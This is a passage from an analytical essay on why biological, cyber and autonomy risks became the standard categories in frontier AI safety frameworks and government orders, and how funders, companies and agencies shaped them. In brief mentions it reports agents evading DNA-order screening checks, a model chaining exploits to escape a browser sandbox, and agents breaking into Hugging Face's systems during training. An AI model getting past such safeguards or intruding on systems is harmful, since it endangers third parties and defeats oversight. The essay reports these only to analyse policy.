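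Later tests of AI agents had similar results. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on programming a laboratory robot, designing DNA fragments, and evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. In a laboratory test, a robot following one model's instructions assembled DNA correctly. This reduces the need for manual laboratory skill, at least for anyone who has such a robot.

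People who already know biology may gain more from AI help than novices. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD biologists planned for a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 with AI help and 0.37 with only the internet, though nobody produced a fully workable plan.

The survey *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. A newer trial adds little to this finding. Reflection, the developer of a model called Beam, compared how much Beam and a rival model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan how to reconstruct a virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. But the trial can't rule out uplift, because the sample was small, one result was far from the rest, and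 nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

There is strong evidence that AI is learning biology, but still only weak evidence that it helps a novice produce a virus. The main laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so its result does not establish how much the models of late 2026 would help.

### Cyber capability in 2026

The evidence on cyber misuse grew faster. In July 2025 no model could get far in OpenAI's simulated break-in at an online retailer unless the testers supplied part of the solution. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent below its High threshold for cyber and didn't treat any model as High until February 2026. By then every member of the Frontier Model Forum already had a framework that named advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

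In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, instead of releasing it publicly. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating, the first of its kind. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

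Some of what Astra had done is hard to dismiss as test-taking. It built a chain of attacks that escaped a protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer when someone opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. In another test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers.

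OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. These measures are good evidence for the view that risk drives priorities, because a company would be unlikely to delay its main product just to fit a risk category.

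Evidence from outside the laboratories followed. On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber defence agency, reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers used cheap open models or bought illegally resold access. They applied existing methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and the agency thought good ordinary security would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

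That supports the choice of cyber as a category, but it fits the developers' thresholds less well. Nearly every member of the Frontier Model Forum treats the discovery of unknown flaws as a major warning sign. The attacks of autumn 2026 mostly relied on known weaknesses that had been left unfixed, so a company could watch carefully for the discovery of unknown flaws while the danger from known ones grew.

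### Comparing the dates

| | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework names it | December 2023 | December 2023 |
| Developers adopt much stronger safeguards | May to July 2025 | August to September 2026 |
| Evidence at that time | Better written plans, no significant uplift in laboratory trials | Working attacks on well-protected software |
| Later evidence | Large gains on computer tasks, small and uncertain gains in the laboratory | A marked rise in AI-assisted attacks |

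The cyber and biology categories both came before the evidence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recalls that it published its framework "well before" models approached critical cyber capabilities. The most expensive cyber measures came after the company had seen what the model could do, while those for biology came when the results were still unclear.

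Proponents of the risk-driven view can explain the difference by severity. A large pandemic could kill millions of people and could not be undone, so it makes sense to act on weaker evidence than one would demand for hacking. This explains the timing of the safeguards fairly well, but it is less helpful in explaining why these categories were on the list in 2023, when developers had expert warnings and forecasts but few results. For that period, the view amounts to saying that people correctly guessed which risks would grow.

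### Acting before proof

Acting on a guess can be reasonable. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a one in a thousand chance each year of a biological attack that kills five million people. The expected loss is 5,000 deaths a year. If AI made the attack 1.4 times as likely, the additional loss would be

0.001 × 0.4 × 5,000,000 = 2,000 deaths a year

and this would justify quite a lot of inconvenience to biology students whose harmless questions a classifier blocks. The 1.4 comes from Hong and colleagues, who were measuring success at laboratory tasks and not the frequency of attacks. At the two ends of their interval, the same sum gives anything from 1,300 fewer deaths to 8,100 more.

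The time that trials take strengthens the case for acting early. In lessons published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, one of the laboratory trial's senior authors reported that it took four people more than a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million. He added that developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. Good safeguards also take months to build, so a company that waited for a trial to prove the danger would only then start building them, perhaps with the dangerous model already on sale.

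The weakness of this argument is that it applies to any danger that someone claims could kill millions of people, including loss of control of AI and an AI error in a nuclear warning system. Precaution can justify putting biological risks on the agenda, but to explain why they came ahead of these other dangers, a defender also needs evidence that they were more likely or easier to prevent.

### How testing shapes the evidence

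People find more evidence of danger where they look harder. Imagine two dangers, each of which would show up in 1% of tests. If a laboratory runs 300 tests for the first and 20 for the second, it has a 95% chance of finding the first at least once and only an 18% chance of finding the second. An official who reads the results might fund more research on the first danger, although the two are equally common.

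The search for risks can be uneven. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI listed seven kinds of evaluation for biological and chemical risk and two for cyber. The seven concentrated on biology, because OpenAI considered biological threats more severe and used the biology results to judge chemistry as well. This was a sensible way to save effort if biological and chemical abilities rise together, but it could have missed a model that was unusually good at chemistry.

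OpenAI did test the agent for other harms, including social bias, invasions of privacy and false answers, mostly by grading its responses to prepared prompts. On one bias test, the agent did worse than an earlier model on questions that had a clear answer, which the company attributed largely to mistaken refusals. Bias wasn't one of the three categories tracked in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), so no capability threshold depended on the result. A counterpart to the biology trials would have compared, say, employers who used the agent to choose between job applicants with employers who didn't. That would have produced evidence of effects on people, the kind that has made the biology studies so influential.

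Heavy testing doesn't only produce alarming results. The most expensive biology trial led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. This shouldn't have happened if, as the objection holds, testing simply produced support for a favoured category.

But lower estimates haven't yet led to a lower priority. After finding no significant effect, Mouton and colleagues wanted to test more models with more researchers, OpenAI called for more work, and METR now wants large trials about twice a year. Each request is scientifically sound, because the early studies were too small. Together, though, they mean that biology studies continue even after a negative result, while a positive result leads to safeguards. Anthropic has at least said that it may remove the ASL-3 protections from a model that turns out not to need them.

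Researchers could reduce the distortion by comparing how many problems testers find per test, or by using records that don't depend on AI laboratories, such as police reports and insurance claims. The British report on cyberattacks is partly such a record, because the attacks would have happened whether or not anyone had tested a model, although it came from an agency whose job is to look for cyberattacks.

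### Predictions for less favoured risks

If priorities follow risk, two dangers with equally good evidence and similar expected harm should get similar amounts of money and staff, whichever category they fall under. Political persuasion by AI may be a test case. Researchers studied it in large randomised trials in 2025, using a method that is also respected in biology, but it is not among OpenAI's three tracked categories, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A defender of the view can fairly answer that a changed vote is less terrible than a pandemic. The comparison would be fair only with an estimate of how many people AI persuasion affects and how badly.

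Fraud may be a better test, because cyber misuse also does much of its damage through stolen money. Meta's framework includes widespread economic damage from scams among its cyber outcomes, according to the Frontier Model Forum. If the risk-driven view is right, other developers should set similar thresholds as losses grow, even if they regard fraud as a consumer problem. If fraud gets serious attention only where it is classed as a cyber risk, then the choice of category is partly shaping priorities.

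If priorities follow the risks, they should also fall when the evidence for a risk weakens. Suppose researchers repeat the laboratory trial with late-2026 models and enough people to detect a modest effect, and find no uplift for novices or experts. Developers who were following the risk would then relax some biological safeguards and move staff to dangers with stronger evidence. If they kept every safeguard and commissioned another biology trial, it would be much harder to believe that they had based their priorities on the evidence.

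## The view that interests and institutions chose the categories

Institutions may keep studying a danger after the evidence for it has weakened, simply because they already employ people who study it. Money, staff and authority may also have determined which AI risks institutions first took up. On this view, the categories that lasted were the ones that suited a foundation willing to pay for experts, a company with a product to sell, or an agency that already had the power to act.

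This view can be true even if everyone involved is sincere. A philanthropist who fears engineered pandemics can pay for experts on pandemics, and the officials those experts advise will then hear more about pandemics than about errors in welfare payments. Allowing for sincerity makes the view more plausible but harder to test, because people who act from conviction often do the same things as people who act from self-interest.

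### Privately funded staff in government

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described one way private money paid for government staff. The money came from Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the foundation's funds. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good and gives a lot of weight to threats to human survival. In 2022 the foundation set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay these specialists' salaries.

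By the autumn of 2023, Horizon fellows were working for the three senators leading on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Most fellows had backgrounds in AI and biotechnology, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, so these offices were well placed to hear about biological risk.

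Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the programme had no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. However, an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 had said that the programme would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, and also that it valued ideological diversity.

Some fellows also worked less on AI law than their job titles suggested. Senator Todd Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had limited involvement in AI policy, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mainly on a law about semiconductors and science. A list of placements can therefore overstate a funder's influence.

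Other interests have placed people in government too. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid some staff in the White House science office. Under Trump, technology executives and investors hold most of the seats on the president's science council, according to the Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026). These appointees probably don't share the aims of Horizon's founders.

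Companies also had far more money for ordinary lobbying. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, put federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at nearly $69 million in 2022. But that total covers every subject from tax to antitrust, and lobbyists have to request meetings with a senator's AI adviser, a position that a fellow may hold.

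### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The more direct evidence concerns the RAND Corporation, the research organisation that later ran one of the first uplift studies. In April and May 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and its senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, had both recently worked in the Biden White House. In April Alstott emailed contacts a plan for licensing advanced AI and claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties.

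That December, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND staff had shaped parts of Biden's executive order. He discussed the findings with a colleague, Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) later published a letter from Senator Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, demanding RAND's records. According to the letter, Politico had found that Alstott and others gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on AI safety. RAND's spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order.

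Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed it. The letter is partisan, and much of it accuses the administration of censorship. Even if Cruz counted correctly, Alstott may not have influenced the order, because he may have recommended measures that he knew his former colleagues already favoured. Licensing, which he had promoted in April, appeared neither in the order nor in any law that Congress passed.

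RAND said that strict guidelines prevent funders from influencing its analysis. But Bordelon's understanding was that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond naming the area it wanted people to work on. If so, RAND's reply doesn't address the funder's main influence, which was choosing the risk category. RAND's own study of biological attacks found that a chatbot gave attackers no significant benefit, so its researchers were evidently free to reach an unwelcome conclusion, but they were still studying biological attacks while no comparable team was studying hiring software.

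The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. It describes how Matheny, while at the White House, recruited Benjamin Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed it each month. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

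The article links Anthropic to Buchanan's work on limiting chip exports. Moskovitz had invested in the company, which urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the limits. This shows only that Anthropic supported the policy several years after Buchanan was hired. The documents concern his hiring and pay and don't show who drafted the 2023 order.

### What AI companies stood to gain

Critics of AI companies argue that talk of extreme danger might suit the companies. It could advertise their products, since a product that might end civilisation must be very powerful. It could also leave politicians less time for copyright, privacy and the treatment of workers, where new rules would quickly cost companies money. Or it could keep out competitors, if it leads to strict safety rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

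Bordelon called the diversion argument one of the easy explanations for the focus on catastrophe. But he thought idealism and lobbying could both explain it, and he said that even critics regarded most effective altruists as true believers. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, agreed that the existential-risk narrative has value for companies, and reported a complaint from researchers on present harms that it helps companies recruit. Some researchers who worry about loss of control dispute that their field takes money and attention away from present harms.

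The argument about competitors was prominent in 2023 because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to license advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench monopolies. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy argued the reverse, that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but not start-ups with less dangerous systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners".

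Many companies fought laws about catastrophic risk, which they should have welcomed if they wanted a diversion or protection from competitors. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass casualties and similar disasters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

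Some in the industry then turned to elections. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, on the blog Pixel Envy, quotes news reports on Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. A linked group launched a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy while states were considering their own safety laws. Groups with ties to effective altruism had championed some of those state policies, so here the industry and the movement were funding opposite sides.

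This is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies jointly promoted catastrophic risk to get the rules they wanted. It doesn't refute the advertising argument, because a company can talk about danger and still oppose regulation. A company might also have preferred a debate about extinction to one about copyright while hoping that neither would produce a law. Showing that preference would require internal documents in which executives compared the two debates, and no public reporting includes any.

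### Agencies that were ready for a security problem

Government officials can start work on a security threat almost immediately, which gives it a practical advantage over many other AI risks. In his order of June 2026, for example, Trump told prosecutors to enforce existing computer-crime laws, asked the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to issue the kind of directive it already issues, and looked for money in existing grant programmes. Most deadlines were 30 or 60 days, which would have been unrealistic if Congress had first needed to create an agency.

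Officials at such agencies can benefit from a category without campaigning for it. Suppose a minister asks who can deal with AI-assisted hacking and who can deal with a model that resists shutdown. Several agencies already have a budget, staff and legal powers to deal with hacking, but for the model that resists shutdown, the minister gets only a promise to set up a working group. The minister may think both dangers are equally serious and still fund the work on hacking.

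But some present harms also already had agencies responsible for them. In April 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department's civil rights division jointly announced that existing law covered discrimination by automated systems. If having an agency were enough, bias would have had about as good a start as cyberattack. Those agencies may have had less money or political support than the security agencies, but in that case power explains the difference better than the mere existence of an agency does.

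The timing is also hard for this view to explain. The National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA had worked on cyber threats for years, yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that cybersecurity was not at first a high priority for the Trump administration. The new factor in April 2026 was Anthropic's Mythos model.

Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government jobs, says that the current lead agencies have that role because AI transformed cybersecurity in particular. Horizon expects a similar advance in biology to bring in the offices that have handled biological incidents. On this account, the danger determines which agency leads, and that fits the risk-driven view better than this one. Horizon has a stake in the subject, since the same article advertised a new fellowship to place AI security staff in federal offices.

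The Treasury's role is hard to explain by its experience. It had done little on AI policy before Mythos, but the order put it in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws, even though more experienced agencies were available. A technology industry source asked in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) what expertise the Treasury had in the area. The most likely explanation is that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was energetic and had access to the president, had taken an early interest. He had called in the heads of the largest banks when Anthropic announced the model.

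### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May 2026, cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, and signed a revised version on 2 June. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the draft in full, so anyone can compare it with the text the White House published.

| | Draft of May 2026 | Order signed on 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
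| What makes a model "covered" | Advanced cyber capabilities | The same |
| Who decides | The director of the NSA | The same |
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Mandatory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Role of the standards agency, NIST | Its director is consulted | The Commerce Secretary is consulted, through NIST's director |

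The remaining differences are small changes of wording. The main result of the dispute was a shorter maximum for the access, which was voluntary for companies in both versions.

Reporters mostly agree on who opposed the draft. Fortune (2026) credits David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, with a successful last-minute campaign against it, and mentions similar calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Semafor adds that officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office were receptive. Musk denied influencing the decision and wrote that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Gizmodo also relays another explanation, that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony.

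The companies were divided. OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not postpone a decision forever. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, revived the proposal with Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Trump approved it once he thought enough of the industry accepted a 30-day limit. More than 60 conservative leaders, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, had also urged him to sign.

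This is good evidence that technology executives and their allies could delay and weaken a presidential order. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by two analysts at the Washington think tank, says it confirms the "astonishing sway" that many people attribute to them. But the risk category didn't change between the two versions of the order, which both measured danger only by cyber capability. Neither version added or removed a risk such as biological misuse, loss of control or discrimination.

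Any narrowing to cyber must have happened before the draft leaked. So must the retreat from licensing. CSIS recounts that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had floated approving AI models much as new medicines are approved, and by May the draft prohibited this. Horizon says the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting. This supports the idea of bureaucratic fit, since a cyber office could be expected to write a cyber order. But the model that caused the alarm was also a cyber threat, so a drafter with no institutional loyalties might well have written the same order.

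### Whether the outcome would have been different

Public records show that Open Philanthropy paid for fellows who worked in important offices, and it is fairly clear that RAND staff supplied text for the 2023 order. This is stronger evidence than most accounts of hidden influence offer, but it does not show what the White House would have written without them. If RAND had refused, officials might have asked another think tank or used their own security staff, and ended up with much the same list of dangers.

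Trump's second term provides an imperfect comparison. His administration revoked Biden's order and disliked the people behind it, and an unnamed source told Axios that the May draft was "just something doomers wanted". Yet Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* pointed out that in May 2026 the administration was reviving government review of models before release, an idea its own officials had mocked. This suggests that a government without sympathy for effective altruism can arrive at such a policy if a model alarms it enough.

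The comparison works less well for 2023, when Mythos did not exist. Biden's order also defined potentially dangerous models more broadly, including those that could help with biological weapons or evade human control as well as those that could aid cyberattacks. The placement of people remains a serious explanation for the two additional categories, because the evidence for them was thin at the time and the experts who promoted them had money and access. It is a much weaker explanation for cyberattack, because two administrations hostile to each other included it.

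Dated drafts of the 2023 order's safety section would help settle whether well-funded outsiders chose its risk categories. If White House staff had already included biological weapons and loss of control in a draft before RAND got involved, RAND probably influenced only the details. If those categories first appeared in RAND's text, while officials were considering other lists, the case that outsiders chose them would be much stronger.

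The equivalent records for the 2026 order would show whether anyone proposed testing for biological as well as cyber capability, and who objected. Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit suing for records about the order, argued in a September 2026 court filing that the government had finalised its framework for frontier models in secret and had not substantively answered the group's requests.

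## Why biological, chemical and cyber misuse became the standard categories

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, more than a year before Biden signed his executive order. The experts' fields included chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity. So RAND's staff probably didn't invent the order's categories, whatever they contributed to it.

At that stage weapons and hacking were two concerns among many. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, lists twelve areas of risk, including cybersecurity and the spread of conventional and unconventional weapons. Others include false answers, unfair treatment of different groups, disinformation, privacy and economic effects. By June 2025 the developers' industry body was describing a consensus that covered only CBRN, cyber and autonomous behaviour.

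That consensus concerned frontier safety frameworks, under which a test result can delay or stop a release. Developers still worked on bias and privacy outside these frameworks. The question is why they included only a few risks in them.

### From twelve risks to three

More than 50 experts helped OpenAI look for problems in GPT-4. The company admitted that its approach probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". It also warned that separating bias, misinformation and harmful content can frame the problem too narrowly. These admissions from a developer clearly support the framing view. But the list of risks did little to constrain OpenAI, because the company set no thresholds at which it would hold a model back.

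In July 2023 leading developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to red-team their models, which means testing them by acting as attackers. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records a promise to give "significant attention" to "bio, chemical, and radiological risks" and to cyber capabilities. The quoted list of risks omits nuclear weapons. The commitment also covered societal risks, according to a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). But biology and cyber were the examples of "national security concerns", a label that associated them with a powerful group of agencies.

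The executive order of 30 October 2023 put a similar list into a legal definition. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use CBRN weapons
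- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception or concealment

A model counted as "dual-use" even if its developer had added safeguards to block access to these abilities. The order dealt with discrimination and fraud in other sections, but neither risk could make a model "dual-use".

Some of the wording has lasted. In July 2023 the worry was that AI could "lower barriers to entry" for people seeking weapons. The order used almost the same phrase, and so does OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which applies it to cyberattacks as well as weapons.

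Developers were writing their own lists at the same time. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. On 26 October, four days before Biden signed the order, OpenAI (2023) described the framework it was developing in an update for the UK summit. In the finished *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December, OpenAI (2023) tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, copy itself and gather resources without help. It called this the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It also wanted separate categories so that specialists in each field could design the tests and safeguards, and a fairly short list for the sake of "operational efficiencies".

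More companies published frameworks after signing commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Meta's framework (2025) covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Meta called these the most urgent catastrophic outcomes and did not want to spread its efforts across "theoretical risks" that its technology might not plausibly present. OpenAI revised its own list in April 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum published *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) in June.

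| Document | Date | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 system card | March 2023 | Twelve, including weapons, cybersecurity, bias, privacy and disinformation |
| Voluntary commitments | July 2023 | Biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber; societal risks |
| Executive Order 14110 (definition) | October 2023 | CBRN; cyber; evasion of human control |
| OpenAI's first framework | December 2023 | CBRN; cyber; persuasion; model autonomy |
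| Meta's first framework | February 2025 | Chemical and biological; cyber |
| OpenAI's revised framework | April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement |
| Frontier Model Forum | June 2025 | CBRN; cyber; advanced autonomous behaviour |

"Consensus" slightly overstates the agreement. The Forum found that each member covered at least two of its three domains, and one member, Meta, had nothing on autonomous behaviour at the time.

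The lists were also far from independent of each other. OpenAI presented its 2023 framework as one way of meeting the July commitments, and the 2025 revision credits Meta's framework for some of its criteria. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample that any developer may copy, takes its four headings mainly from a draft of the EU's code of practice and warns that it isn't METR's idea of a perfect framework. Because companies read each other's documents this closely, their agreement is only weak evidence that each examined the dangers and came to the same conclusion, though the list may still be a good one.

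### Four possible explanations

A risk could have become a standard category because it was severe or because companies could test for it. It could also have helped if a government body already dealt with that kind of danger, or if politicians of both major American parties would accept it as a legitimate concern.

All of the proposed explanations fit biological misuse. It is severe, government agencies have long been responsible for preventing it, testers can ask a model questions about virology, and both parties oppose bioterrorism. The explanations largely fit cyberattack too. The two best-established categories therefore give almost no evidence about which explanation is right. The risks that were added to or dropped from the lists are much better evidence.

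### OpenAI's five criteria

The most detailed public account of how a developer chooses comes from the April 2025 revision. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is:

- *plausible*: someone can identify a chain of causes leading from frontier AI to severe harm
- *measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm
- *severe*: the result could be death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage
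- *net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of 2021
- *instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right

Meta's framework included all of these criteria except "measurable". The difference is small in practice, because Meta counted a risk as plausible only if it could define a threat scenario to simulate.

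A risk has to meet all five criteria, so a danger could be far worse than a cyberattack and still stay off the list because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI left persuasion off both this list and a second one, its research categories, which it created for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria.

### Persuasion against the criteria

Persuasion meets the *plausible* criterion fairly easily. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that a model at its High level of persuasion could dramatically affect elections, and that one at the Critical level would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". A campaign of false messages could also conceivably set off mass violence between two ethnic groups, and the criterion requires only a causal path of that kind.

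Researchers can measure a chatbot's persuasiveness by comparing the opinions of people who have talked to it with those of people who haven't. But a shift of a few points in a survey shows little about whether a model could sway a whole country. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, thought the risk was hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than weapons or hacking. That concern is reasonable, but biology has a similar gap between the test and the harm. OpenAI tracked biology even though good scores on written plans didn't show how novices would do in a laboratory.

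The *severe* test is much harder for persuasion to meet, because OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A stolen election wouldn't count unless it led to deaths or an economic crash. Fraud could count in principle, but a scam that took $1,000 from each victim would need 200 million victims to cause $200 billion of damage.

OpenAI applied this test less strictly to AI self-improvement, which it added to the tracked list in the same revision. The worry is that if a model speeds up AI research, new capabilities will arrive faster than people can oversee them, and severe harm will follow. If such an indirect path to harm is enough for self-improvement, it's not obvious why persuasion is excluded when a manipulated election could lead to a war.

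The *net new* test covers scale, attacker and cost as well as outcome, so propaganda can pass it despite being ancient. OpenAI had argued in 2023 that a model could generate content as persuasive as its abilities allowed at almost no cost. A small group in 2021 could not have held a million tailored conversations a day. Cyberattacks also predate AI and pass for much the same reason.

The final test, *instantaneous or irremediable*, excludes most ordinary influence campaigns, because they work slowly and journalists, courts and later elections can undo some of the damage. The case for excluding extreme persuasion is weaker. People who have changed their minds don't usually feel that anything needs remedying, so a sufficiently persuasive system could remove the wish to correct the harm. OpenAI's own 2023 definition of Critical persuasion, the ability to get almost anyone to act against their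 natural interest, describes such a danger.

Persuasion probably fails the severity criterion as OpenAI defines it, and whether it meets the measurability and irremediability criteria is debatable. OpenAI hasn't published an assessment against each criterion. The framework refers to its definition of severe harm and concludes that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

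OpenAI also argued that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its part in an industry coalition on marking the origin of digital content, and to its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the other measures that were to replace tracking: rules on how its models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

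In April 2025, OpenAI moved some of what its 2023 framework had tested under persuasion into other categories. Deception by a model became part of a research category on undermining safeguards, and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) became part of a research category on long-range autonomy. The main topic dropped was mass political persuasion. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not deploy a model that still scored High in any category after safeguards, so a persuasion result could in theory have stopped a release, which has not been possible under the framework since April 2025.

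Several critics in Goldman and Kahn's article objected to the decision. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and ethics, said it ignored context, because persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children or to people under authoritarian governments. This is a good argument against OpenAI's criteria, but it doesn't show that the company applied them wrongly, since harm to a child is far below its threshold for severity.

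Oren Etzioni, the founder of a group that fights AI-manipulated media, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. He offered no evidence of that motive, and it doesn't easily explain the categories OpenAI kept. The company later paused part of its training because of cyber risk, which must have cost much more than a persuasion test would have.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, said it would be a "troubling trend" if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their models were getting closer to posing it. One could check whether this happened at OpenAI by looking at its internal persuasion scores from the months before the change.

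Meta's treatment of fraud as a cyber outcome makes the boundary look rather arbitrary. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 successor to its first framework, includes scams such as pig butchering, in which a fraudster fakes a friendship or romance before asking for money. The framework lists AI abilities such as choosing victims, inventing a personality and winning trust over many messages. These are all persuasion skills, and they count as a cyber risk because the victims lose money. If a model used the same skills to change votes, that use would not clearly fit any of Meta's three categories.

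### Manipulation returns in 2026

Persuasion returned as a risk category in May 2026, under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI (2026) published a second framework that month to explain how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The framework had to cover harmful manipulation because the code lists it as one of four systemic risks.

OpenAI describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. It gives no tiers for manipulation, and says only that the approach "remains exploratory" and that monitoring after release may work better than evaluating models beforehand.

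Severity was no longer much of an obstacle. The legal framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, so the $1,000 scam would need only a little over a million victims to qualify if regulators treated it as one incident. Its description of manipulation also names election interference. If OpenAI had dropped persuasion mainly because the harm was not severe enough, it would probably have started building thresholds once a lower bar applied. It may still do so, but the first version suggests that the difficulty of testing, or a reluctance to try, mattered more.

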